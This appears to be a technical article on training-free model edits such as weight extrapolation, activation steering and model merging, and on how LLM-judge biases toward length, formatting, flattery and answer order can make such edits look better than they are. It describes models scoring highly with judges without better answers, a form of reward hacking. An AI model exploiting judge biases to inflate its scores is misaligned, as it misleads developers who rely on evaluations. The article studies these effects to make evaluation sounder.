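# Training-free model edits chosen by LLM judges, and whether their gains hold up elsewhere

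## LLM judges, win rates and edits made without training

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used to score an answer or pick the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models. Developers rely on such judges because most chatbot requests, such as those for an explanation, a cover letter or advice on a vague bug report, have no answer key. They use the verdicts to help rank chatbots, assess whether a new training method works, and decide which version of a model to keep.

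A developer can alter a finished model without training it any further, for instance by pushing its weights a little further in some direction or by adding a sentence to its instructions. It sometimes takes very little effort to produce dozens of variants this way, and an LLM judge then picks the winner. The winner may give better answers, or it may give answers of about the same quality in a length, style or layout that the judge prefers. The judge's score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

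### From verdicts to a win rate

To compare two answers, the evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the user's question, both answers under neutral labels, and instructions on what to weigh, such as helpfulness, accuracy and missing information. The judge picks one answer or declares a tie. A judge can also grade a single answer, usually from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described both designs and made LLM judging standard practice. It also added a variant for mathematics that includes a reference solution in the prompt, because GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to simple problems. GPT-4 did so 14 times in 20 with the ordinary prompt and 3 times in 20 with the solution supplied.

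Many LLM judges lean towards whichever answer comes first, so evaluators either shuffle the order at random or ask twice with the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues asked twice and declared a winner only if the same answer won in both positions. They counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

To score a whole model, the evaluator repeats the comparison over a fixed list of prompts and against a fixed opponent. The opponent is a set of stored answers, one per prompt and usually from another model; each is the baseline answer for its prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline answer, ties counting half:

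$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

The win rate, in percent, is $100 \times (W + T/2) / N$, where $W$ is the number of wins, $T$ the number of ties and $N$ the number of prompts. With 230 wins, 60 ties and 210 losses over 500 prompts, the win rate is 100 × (230 + 30) / 500, or 52%. A model that reproduces the baseline answers exactly scores 50%, and swapping model and baseline turns 52% into 48%.

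*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) writes the win rate as an average, $100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x[f]$, where $f$ is the judge's preference for the model's answer on prompt $x$. This form also covers benchmarks where $f$ can take values other than 0, ½ and 1. Some use the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict, and others give a strong preference more weight than a slight one. A 52% win rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't measure the same thing as 52% on another.

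### Why judges took the place of human raters

Researchers adopted LLM judges mostly to save money and time. The *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists the costs for AlpacaEval, one of the main benchmarks. A thousand judgments from crowdworkers cost $300 and took about 10.2 hours. The same number from its GPT-4 judge cost $13.60 and took about 24 minutes. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark's forerunner, simulated human preferences for $6 per thousand, a fiftieth of the human price.

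LLM judges gained acceptance partly because they cost little, and partly because Zheng and colleagues persuaded people in a 2023 paper that the judges' verdicts were not arbitrary. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often repeated claim that LLM judges agree with people in over 80% of cases, "the same level" as people among themselves, comes from these results. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

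The result is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems when the comparison is between two versions of one model. Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models that were far apart, and a model and a lightly edited copy of it are very closely matched. On AlpacaEval, the GPT-4 judge matched the majority of crowdworkers 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single crowdworker judged against the others, but a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2%. AlpacaEval's maintainers advise against replacing human evaluation with the benchmark in high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

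### The three usual benchmarks

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measures how steady LLM judges are on three benchmarks, chosen because they appear often in published papers on improving finished models.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 single-turn prompts, which the AlpacaFarm team assembled from five public collections to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demonstration. GPT-4 Turbo is the default judge and also wrote the baseline answers. A run costs under $10 and takes less than three minutes. A model's win rate depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-4 scored 95.3% in the first version, which used answers from the older text-davinci-003 as the baseline, and 23.6% in version 2.0, which has a stronger baseline and a new judge. AlpacaEval now also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of the result if both answers were equally long.

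MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. GPT-4 scores the model's answer in each turn from 1 to 10, and the model's result is the average over the 160 turns. GPT-4 doesn't compare the answers with a baseline, so there is no win rate.

Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 of those questions, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each one for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled 500 from the highest-rated topics. The first release used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and answers from GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. The judge first writes its own solution, then chooses one of five verdicts, from "much better" through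 a tie to "much worse". It judges each pair of answers in both orders, so evaluating a model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20. Version 2.0 has 500 hard coding and mathematics prompts, with the OpenAI reasoning model o3-mini as the baseline, and a creative-writing set with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. The default judge is GPT-4.1 in the version 2.0 code that Yorke (2026) ran for *Behind Aggregate Scores*, but the documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the official choice, so two papers that report "Arena-Hard v2.0" results may have used different judges.

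### Edits made without training

A training-free edit changes a finished model's weights, activations, decoding or instructions without further training. There are five common kinds. Weight extrapolation moves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, further in the direction that preference training moved them. Model merging blends the weights of two or more models trained from the same base model. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each word, during generation. A decoding change alters how the system picks the next word or chooses among several finished answers. An instruction change rewrites the model's standing instructions on how to respond.

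Best-of-*n* sampling is a popular decoding change that needs a second model, called a reward model. The system generates *n* answers to the same prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A reward model is trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled, to give an answer a single numerical score. Like an LLM judge, it evaluates answers, but it does so without a written instruction or a stated reason. Developers use reward models both inside an edit, as here, and to choose between edits.

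Different kinds of training-free edits can serve the same purpose. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, compares activation steering with plain prompting, partly using judge scores for coherence and relevance. Changing the instructions takes the least effort and can have a surprisingly large effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate from 50.0% to 64.3% just by telling it to answer in as much detail as possible.

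The alternative, fine-tuning, continues a model's training and needs far more computing power. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune models of four to eight billion parameters, with LLM judges supplying the reward. One run, at the heavy end for fine-tuning, took about 120 hours on four machines with eight A100 processors each, plus four more machines for the judges. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed four A100s for the ordinary preference training they ran as a comparison, while their weight extrapolation of a seven-billion-parameter model needs one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

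Because these edits cost less than training, a developer can try more versions of them. Most have an edit strength, a number that sets how large the change is, and nobody can work out the right value by inspecting the model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice in activation steering as ad hoc tuning. Too little strength does nothing useful and too much damages the answers, so developers try values until one works. At AlpacaEval's price and speed, judging fifty versions costs less than $500 and takes less than two and a half hours. Even with the time the model needs to write its answers, a developer can finish all fifty in a day. The reinforcement-learning run of Liu and colleagues takes about five days to produce one version.

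### What a measured gain is made of

Suppose an edited model's win rate is six points above the original's. Better answers are one possible source of those points, and there are three others:

$$G_j = Q + S + P_j + \varepsilon$$

$G_j$ is the gain under judge $j$. $Q$ is the part of that gain that comes from better answers. $S$ is the part from shared judge bias, a preference unrelated to quality that several judges have in common. $P_j$ is the part from preferences peculiar to judge $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

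The split adapts a statistical model from *CyclicJudge* (2026), which breaks a single score into the average that a panel of judges would give the model, the effects of the prompt and of the particular answer generated, a constant offset for each judge, and a residual. The panel's average includes any bias the whole panel shares, so adding more judges with the same taste never separates $Q$ from $S$. The constant offset, a judge's general harshness or leniency, cancels when one subtracts the original model's score from the edited model's under the same judge. The judge's particular reaction to whatever the edit changed does not cancel. *CyclicJudge* leaves that reaction in the residual, but the split gives it a separate term, $P_j$, because it matters when choosing an edit.

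An LLM judge's average score can stay stable while many of its individual verdicts change. Yorke ran the default Arena-Hard judge three times on identical answers, with a fixed model version and the temperature at zero. The overall score stayed within about a point (52.8, 54.0, 53.5) because the changes went both ways and mostly cancelled, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Grades of single answers also vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges graded answers to 29 questions 50 times over, and 44.7% of the variance in scores arose within the same question. The finite list of prompts adds noise too, and Ayyagari found that it contributes more than the judge's inconsistency to uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

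An example for $P_j$ comes from *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the post that launched Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible. Its win rate rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, nearly twice the gain. Repeat runs of the GPT-4 Turbo judge on the unedited model differed by only 0.3 points, so rerun noise is a poor explanation for the gains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed answers may also be more helpful, and the win rates don't show how much of the rise under either judge was deserved.

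$S$ is the hardest part to detect, because a second judge tends to confirm it. Liu and colleagues found that a small model trained to score highly with one judge also scored very well with GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. Its answers were not better. Training searches much more extensively than a sweep over a few settings, so an edit may never inflate scores that much, but agreement between two judges still does not prove that the edit improved the answers.

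In an invented example, a user asks at what temperature water boils on a 3,000-metre mountain, and why. The first answer reads, "About 90 °C. Air pressure is lower up there, so water boils before it gets as hot." The second is four times as long but no more correct. It opens with the heading "Boiling Point at High Altitude", puts the figure in bold, spreads the same explanation over three bullet points and repeats the figure at the end.

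Suppose the first answer is the baseline answer, and the original model writes something so similar that the judge calls a tie. The edited model writes the second answer, which the judge prefers to the baseline. If this happens on 60 of 500 prompts and nothing else changes, 60 ties become wins, each worth an extra half-point. The win rate rises by six percentage points, even though $Q$ is zero.

If most other judges would still call those 60 pairs ties, the six points belong to $P_j$. This is a judge-specific gain, an improvement that appears under the judge used for selection and shrinks or vanishes under other measures. A developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the top scorer is prone to get one, because a large $P_j$ and a lucky $\varepsilon$ raise the score as readily as a large $Q$. If most judges would also choose the longer answer, the points belong to $S$ and will remain under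 a different judge. Human raters might choose it too, some because they share the bias toward length and some because the bold figure really is quicker to find. In the second case the layout has helped the reader, so part of the gain belongs in $Q$.

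## How a training-free edit is made and tuned

Weight extrapolation is the easiest of these edits to write down because it is one line of arithmetic on two sets of weights. After a long first stage of training on raw text, most chat models go through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them to imitate example answers, and then preference training. Extrapolation needs the weights from before and after preference training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method as ExPO in an April preprint titled *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. The conference version of July 2025 has a revised text and a new title, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*.

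### Extending a line through the weights

The formula is

$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for all the model's weights after supervised fine-tuning, $\theta_1$ for the same model's weights after preference training, and $\theta_2$ for the edited weights. $\alpha$ is the edit strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the edit changes nothing, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it moves the weights further in the same direction as preference training, by half the distance that training moved them.

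Suppose a model has only three weights, which are 0.500, −0.200 and 0.100 before preference training and 0.520, −0.210 and 0.100 afterwards. The differences are +0.020, −0.010 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit adds half of each difference to the trained weights, which gives 0.530, −0.215 and 0.100. The third weight stays the same because preference training did not change it.

Why should this help? Let $\omega(\theta)$ be how well a model with weights $\theta$ satisfies human preferences. Nobody can write that function down, so Zheng, Wang and colleagues use the average score from a reward model as a stand-in. Write $\Delta\theta$ for $\theta_1 - \theta_0$ and walk along the line from $\theta_0$ in that direction. For short distances a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight slope, gives

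$$\omega(\theta_0 + \gamma\,\Delta\theta) \approx \omega(\theta_0) + \gamma\,\nabla\omega(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the walk arrives at $\theta_1$, so the slope term must be roughly $\omega(\theta_1) - \omega(\theta_0)$. That difference is positive if preference training did any good. Now walk a little further, to $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$:

$$\omega(\theta_2) \approx \omega(\theta_1) + \alpha\,[\omega(\theta_1) - \omega(\theta_0)]$$

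If preference training raised the score from 3 to 4, half a step more should bring it to 4.5.

The argument holds only while the slope stays roughly constant, which it won't do forever. Suppose the true score along the line is $3 + 1.2\gamma - 0.2\gamma^2$. This curve also passes through 3 at $\theta_0$ and 4 at $\theta_1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the score is 4.35, slightly below the 4.5 predicted by a constant slope. It peaks at 4.8 when $\alpha = 2$, and by $\alpha = 5$ it is back at 3, so the edit has undone the entire gain from preference training. The scores at $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ aren't enough to locate the peak, so somebody has to search for $\alpha$.

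Zheng, Wang and colleagues give three reasons to think the distances are short. The usual preference-training algorithms penalize a model for drifting far from its starting point. Preference training also tends to take fewer and smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning. And in Zephyr, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, preference training moved the weights by 0.036 on a standard measure of distance, while supervised fine-tuning had moved them by 0.99, about 28 times as far. To check the straight-line approximation, they built blends of several public models with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the reward score rose with $\gamma$ as the formula predicts. That is encouraging, but the test covers only blends between two trained models, and extrapolation goes beyond that range.

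The edit amplifies whatever preference training taught, including any bad habits. To test this, researchers sorted the training pairs so that the model learned first from pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the other. They then extrapolated from a model that had completed 10% of the training. The best strength was 0.2, compared with 8.0 for a model trained on randomly ordered data, and the reward after extrapolation was 4.69 instead of 5.82. After 40% of the training on sorted pairs, no strength they tried improved the score.

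### Choosing the strength

The best value of $\alpha$ varied widely. It was 8.0 for a copy of Zephyr that had completed 10% of its preference training, 2.5 at 20%, 0.5 at 40% and 0.3 for the fully trained model. A copy trained for 20% of the steps with AdaGrad, a slower optimizer, did best at 15. The team found these values by trial and error. For the copy that did best at 2.5, they tried 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2.5. Each trial took about five minutes on one A100 processor, so the search took about half a GPU-hour, compared with about 12 GPU-hours for full preference training.

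The edit was tuned for twelve public models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, by trying a fixed grid of five values: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Each edited model answered 1,000 development prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions and answers with preference labels from GPT-4. A reward model called RM-Mistral-7B scored the answers, and the value with the highest average score was selected. In the reported results, the edit raised all twelve models' scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

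This is safer than running AlpacaEval at all five strengths and keeping the best result, because the choice of $\alpha$ used neither AlpacaEval's 805 prompts nor its GPT-4 Turbo judge. Lucky verdicts ($\varepsilon$) or that judge's particular preferences ($P_j$) may still affect the reported gain, but they can't explain why one strength beat the other four.

Shared judge bias, $S$, is different. If RM-Mistral-7B and GPT-4 Turbo both score a certain style highly, the strength chosen with the reward model will produce more of that style, and the judge will score the result higher. The two scorers may also be less independent than they look. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, so $\Delta\theta$ already reflected the preferences of a model closely related to the benchmark judge before anyone chose a strength.

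Seven of the twelve models ended up at 0.5, the highest strength in the grid. The reward model might well have given a stronger edit a higher score for those seven, so 0.5 is the grid's limit and not a meaningful optimum. The cap probably helped, though, by limiting how far the search could optimise for the reward model's preferences.

Some of the paper's other comparisons have no separate test. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues compare training data, optimizers and preference-training algorithms, they report rewards on the same UltraFeedback development prompts that they used to choose $\alpha$. The rise from 4.37 to 6.08 in their default setup is far too big to be luck, but the rises of 0.02 and 0.07 that two of the algorithms show on a Mistral model could arise by chance from picking the best of five tries.

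### Where extrapolation fails

The method did badly with a raw pretrained model as $\theta_0$ and its fine-tuned version as $\theta_1$. The edit usually failed to improve the answers, and some edited models collapsed, struggling to end an answer or producing stray formatting tokens. The likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning moves the weights much further than preference training does and teaches the model new things, such as the chat format.

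Even $\alpha = 0.1$ severely degraded Storm-7B, a model that had been through three rounds of preference training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues suspect that it had already overfitted to the reward model used in its training. If so, a model tuned hard against an automated scorer is a poor candidate for an edit that moves it further in the same direction.

For a Mistral model trained with KTO, one of the seven preference-training algorithms compared, none of the five strengths beat the unedited model, although a Llama 3 model trained with KTO gained a little. Extrapolation also added nothing after three passes over the training data instead of one. In most cases, the edit magnified the side effects of preference training on other tasks, including losses in grade-school mathematics, which a reward model scoring chat answers is unlikely to detect.

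A strength of 0.1 worked best for one version of Zephyr but ruined Storm-7B, so a strength that suits one model is weak evidence about what will suit another.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering edits a language model without changing its weights. The model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Activation steering adds a steering vector, a list of the same length, to that stream at one layer.

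Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, study the most common way of getting the vector, called difference-in-means. Say the target behaviour is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whatever the facts. The model answers each training prompt twice, once under an instruction to always agree and once under an instruction to put accuracy first. A user who believes that vitamins replace exercise gets warm agreement in one answer and a polite correction in the other. The researchers then drop the instructions, run both answers back through the model and record the activations at layer $\ell$, usually averaged over all the tokens of the answer. With 128 such pairs, the vector is the average for one group of answers minus the average for the other:

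$$v^{(\ell)} = \bar{a}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{a}_{\text{accurate}}$$

The two terms on the right are the average activations at layer $\ell$ for the agreeing and the accurate answers. Both answers in a pair deal with the same prompt, so the topic should largely cancel and leave the behaviour. During generation the edit replaces the activation $h$ at that layer:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v^{(\ell)}$$

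A positive $\alpha$ pushes toward the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the agreeing answers average (0.9, 0.2) while the accurate ones average (0.5, 0.3), so the vector is (0.4, −0.1). At $\alpha = 2$, an activation of (0.6, 0.6) becomes (1.4, 0.4). At $\alpha = 10$, it becomes (4.6, −0.4), which is far from both averages.

The formula doesn't specify which layer to use or what strength to apply. Hundia and colleagues tried layers 10 to 31 at strengths 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which gave 110 versions for each behaviour on each model. With 32 validation prompts per behaviour, that makes 3,520 answers to grade. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, from −5 to 5 for behaviours with a clear opposite and from 0 to 5 for the rest.

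A judge asked such a narrow question can give incoherent text a good score. One test of corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, asked Google's Gemma 2 whether it would accept being changed to write in the style of a particular book. At strength 2 the steered model agreed cheerfully and asked which book, and the judge gave it +5. At strength 10 it agreed but then repeated one phrase over and over, and the judge still gave it +3. That is 0.8 on the study's rescaled range from 0 to 1, above the unsteered model's average of 0.59 for this behaviour. A sweep that used only the behaviour score could therefore rate a broken model above the original.

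Hundia and colleagues therefore had the judge grade fluency separately, from 0 to 2, and the repetitive answer got 0. They kept a setting only if more than 28 of its 32 answers scored at least 1. This filter should catch collapse but little else, because the judge is instructed to disregard relevance, completeness and informativeness. A fluent answer that doesn't address the question passes.

The judge can also misgrade the unsteered answers, which inflates the measured gain. When asked to choose between a small reward now and a larger one in a year, the same model without steering replied that it was an AI and didn't want rewards. The judge gave this answer −5, which means a clear focus on the long term on the study's scale, where 0 means no clear stance. The steered version said it would take the smaller reward now and got +5. Arguably, half of that ten-point difference comes from grading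 the original answer −5 instead of 0.

The main purpose of the study was to shorten the sweep. For each layer the researchers computed how well the two groups of training activations separate along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

$P^+$ and $P^-$ are the positions of the two groups on the line, so $d'$ is the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Computing $d'$ requires no new answers and no judge. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ means testing 5 versions instead of 110, and it recovered a median of 89% of the full sweep's improvement. Trying the top three layers means testing 15 versions and recovered a median of 100%. These figures are for vectors averaged over the whole answer. They fall to 33% and 90% for vectors from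 the last token alone.

A shorter sweep saves money and lowers the chance of selecting a version that scored well by luck. The final scores came from 32 held-out prompts per behaviour, which is good practice, but GPT-4o-mini graded both these and the tuning outputs.

A task with an answer key doesn't need a judge. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) built their vectors from a model's own right and wrong answers to labeled questions. They searched layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32, chose the settings by accuracy on validation questions, and reported accuracy on a separate test set. A strength near 1 in the middle layers usually worked best. On two tasks, though, the search selected strengths of 8 and 32, and accuracy fell by 13 and 21 points on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects that wasn't used to choose the settings. When Cui and Chen limited the strength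 to 5, the average loss on those two tasks shrank to 9%.

An automated scorer can also be used earlier, to make the vector. In *Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model called PairRM ranks them (in one variant, the model ranks its own answers). The high-ranked and low-ranked answers are the two sides of the contrast, and the steered model then repeats the process. PairRM's rankings therefore affect the direction of the edit as well as its size. If PairRM ranks answers with numbered lists higher, the vector will probably steer the model toward numbered lists.

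Zhu and colleagues reported their results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with a different judge, GPT-4o. Their AlpacaEval scores levelled off or fell slightly after the fourth or fifth round, depending on the variant. A developer who uses those scores to stop at the best round has still tuned the edit on the benchmark.

### Letting a search pick the edit

Extrapolation has one number to choose and steering has two. Model merging can have many more. The usual recipe starts from a base model and several experts, which are copies of the base fine-tuned for different tasks:

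$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Each $\lambda_i$ sets how much of expert $i$ goes into the mix. ExPO is the special case with one expert and a coefficient above 1. With ten experts and five possible values for each coefficient, there are almost ten million combinations, so developers use a search algorithm to choose the coefficients.

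An evolutionary search scores a set of candidate merges, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. Akiba and colleagues popularized the approach in 2024. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they searched over both the mixing weights and the order of the layers to combine a Japanese model with a mathematics model, and that the result did very well at mathematics in Japanese. One such search took 1,000 trials, according to *Model Merging* (2026), and most of the computation goes into generating and grading answers for every candidate. A newer method called MERGE³ cuts that computation fifty-fold by estimating each candidate's ability statistically. This reduction is welcome, although it also makes it easier to try many more candidates.

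Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, let the models themselves move through the space of possible weights. They start with ten experts and blend pairs of them to get twenty. In each round every model $x_i$ updates its direction of travel $v_i$:

$$v_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{C}\left[r_v\phi_v v_i + r_p\phi_p(p_i - x_i) + r_g\phi_g(g - x_i) - r_w\phi_w(g_w - x_i)\right]$$

The terms keep some of the old direction, pull the model toward the best point it has visited ($p_i$) and the best that any model has found ($g$), and push it away from the worst ($g_w$). The $\phi$ values set how strong each influence is, the $r$ values are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $C$ rescales the total. The model then takes a step in the new direction. The last term is also extrapolation, but away from the worst model found so far instead of an earlier checkpoint.

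With twenty models and up to fifty rounds, the search scores up to 1,000 versions, not counting those scored while tuning the method's own settings, such as the $\phi$ values. The developer chooses the score used to compare versions. Feng and colleagues used accuracy on 200 questions for some tasks and average reward on 200 instructions for others.

One experiment used the same search with two reward models, one rewarding long, comprehensive answers and the other rewarding short, direct ones. On test prompts, the first search raised the long-answer score from 0.642 for the best starting expert to 0.770, and the second raised the short-answer score from 0.490 to 0.639. These gains show that the search moved answers toward whichever style the reward model favored, but they don't show that the answers got better.

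They also ran the search with an LLM judge. For 16 topics that people had nominated, such as electric vehicles and PhD applications, Google's Gemini wrote 25 validation prompts per topic and graded the answers from 1 to 10. With up to 1,000 versions compared on 25 prompts, one could easily score best by luck. People preferred the edited model's answers in 70.8% of comparisons on average, which is reassuring overall. But the judge's scores were a poor guide to where the edit had helped most. They rose by a similar amount on every topic, between 0.92 and 1.36 points, while the share of comparisons in which people preferred the edited model's answers ranged from 44% to 96%.

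A successor, *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), improves the search by training a small neural network on past trials to turn poor coefficients into better ones. It proposes a set of new candidates at each step, 20 when there are ten experts. After each round, the best merges replace the experts as inputs to the next. EvoGM selects merges by their accuracy on a validation set, which has 200 questions by default.

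A small validation set can mislead even when answers are scored against a key. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the winning merge beat the best single expert by 10.0 points on the validation questions and 10.9 on the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it led by 4.3 points in validation but trailed by 0.8 on the test. The MMLU-Pro validation scores that Jiang and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that validation used only 70 questions and that the 4.3-point lead amounted to three of them.

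Search can also tune decoding. Feng and colleagues tried a version of their method that leaves the weights unchanged and mixes the next-token probabilities of eight models in proportions the search chooses. This version is only a prototype, but it doesn't require the models to share an architecture.

Decoding guided by a reward model is a different kind of search, because it goes on for as long as the model is in use. In best-of-*n* sampling the reward model picks a winner for every prompt. With $n = 16$ and 500 prompts, it reads 8,000 answers and keeps 500. A finer-grained form applies the reward model to unfinished answers. At each step the system picks the continuation $y$ that maximizes

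$$\log p(y \mid x) + w\, r(x, y)$$

where $p$ is the model's own probability for the continuation, $x$ is the text so far, $r$ is the reward and $w$ is the edit strength. The developer still has to choose $n$ or $w$. If an LLM judge makes that choice, the final system reflects two automated tastes, the reward model's in every answer and the judge's in the setting.

The table sets out who or what makes the choice in each case.

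| Edit | What varies | Versions tried | Score that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO on public models (Zheng, Wang and colleagues) | Edit strength | 5 per model | Reward model, 1,000 prompts |
| Difference-in-means steering (Hundia and colleagues) | Layer and strength | 110 per behaviour and model; 5 or 15 with $d'$ | GPT-4o-mini behaviour score after a fluency filter, 32 prompts |
| Steering from labeled questions (Cui and Chen) | Layer and strength | A grid of 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32 | Accuracy on validation questions |
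| Self-improving steering (Zhu and colleagues) | The answers that define the vector | Several answers per prompt, over repeated rounds | PairRM, or the model's own ranking |
| Evolutionary merging (Akiba and colleagues) | Mixing weights and layer order | 1,000 in one search | Validation score |
| Model Swarms (Feng and colleagues) | The weights of 20 models | Up to 1,000 per search | Accuracy or reward model, 200 prompts; or Gemini judge, 25 prompts |
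| EvoGM (Jiang and colleagues) | Mixing weights | 20 per step with ten experts, over several rounds | Accuracy, 200 questions by default |
| Best-of-*n* sampling | The answer returned | *n* answers per prompt | Reward model, on every prompt |

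## What LLM judges reward besides quality

Researchers test whether a judge rewards a feature for its own sake by changing that feature, keeping the content the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding new information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three judges called a tie when they compared two identical answers, so the padding caused the failures.

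Those judges are long out of date, and 23 answers is a small sample. Later researchers kept the design but made subtler changes and tested many more features.

### Flip rates for newer judges

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, is the widest recent catalogue, covering twelve biases. They start from pairs of answers in which human raters have picked the better one. To test for biases toward features of style, they use Gemini 2.0 Flash to add the feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one, changing as little else as possible. They keep only the rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees with the human raters. To test for order bias, they leave the text alone and move the worse answer to first place.

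They report a flip rate, which is the percentage of pairs a judge got right before the change but gets wrong afterwards. The table gives the rates for the biases most relevant to an edit. Skywork V2 is a reward model, which scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect it.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 | Skywork V2 (Llama 8B) |
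|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 22.1 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| Confident tone | 35.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Agreeing with or flattering the user | 39.7 | 8.1 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 13.7 |
| Emotional tone | 22.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Citations and authority | 28.2 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
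| Specific-sounding detail | 45.5 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Coming first | 52.8 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 25.4 | – |

The stronger judges, all released in 2025, do far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but each still has a weakness: length for o4-mini, formatting for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and answer order for Kimi K2. Small models fine-tuned specifically for judging did much worse. Auto-J-13B, for example, flipped on 73.8% of the length pairs, which is a concern for anyone running a sweep with a small local judge.

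Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicts these weaknesses poorly. Skywork V2 and another reward model of the same size both agreed with the human raters on about 83% of the original pairs, but Skywork V2's overall flip rate was 11.4% and the other model's was 23.3%.

Flip rates may overstate bias in strong judges. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 verdicts out of 4,504. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's flips therefore look like bias, while many of Claude's may be ordinary inconsistency or side effects of the rewriting.

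The filter probably has the opposite effect. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have rejected some of the others because the extra length biased its own verdict. The remaining pairs are ones that at least one strong judge got right.

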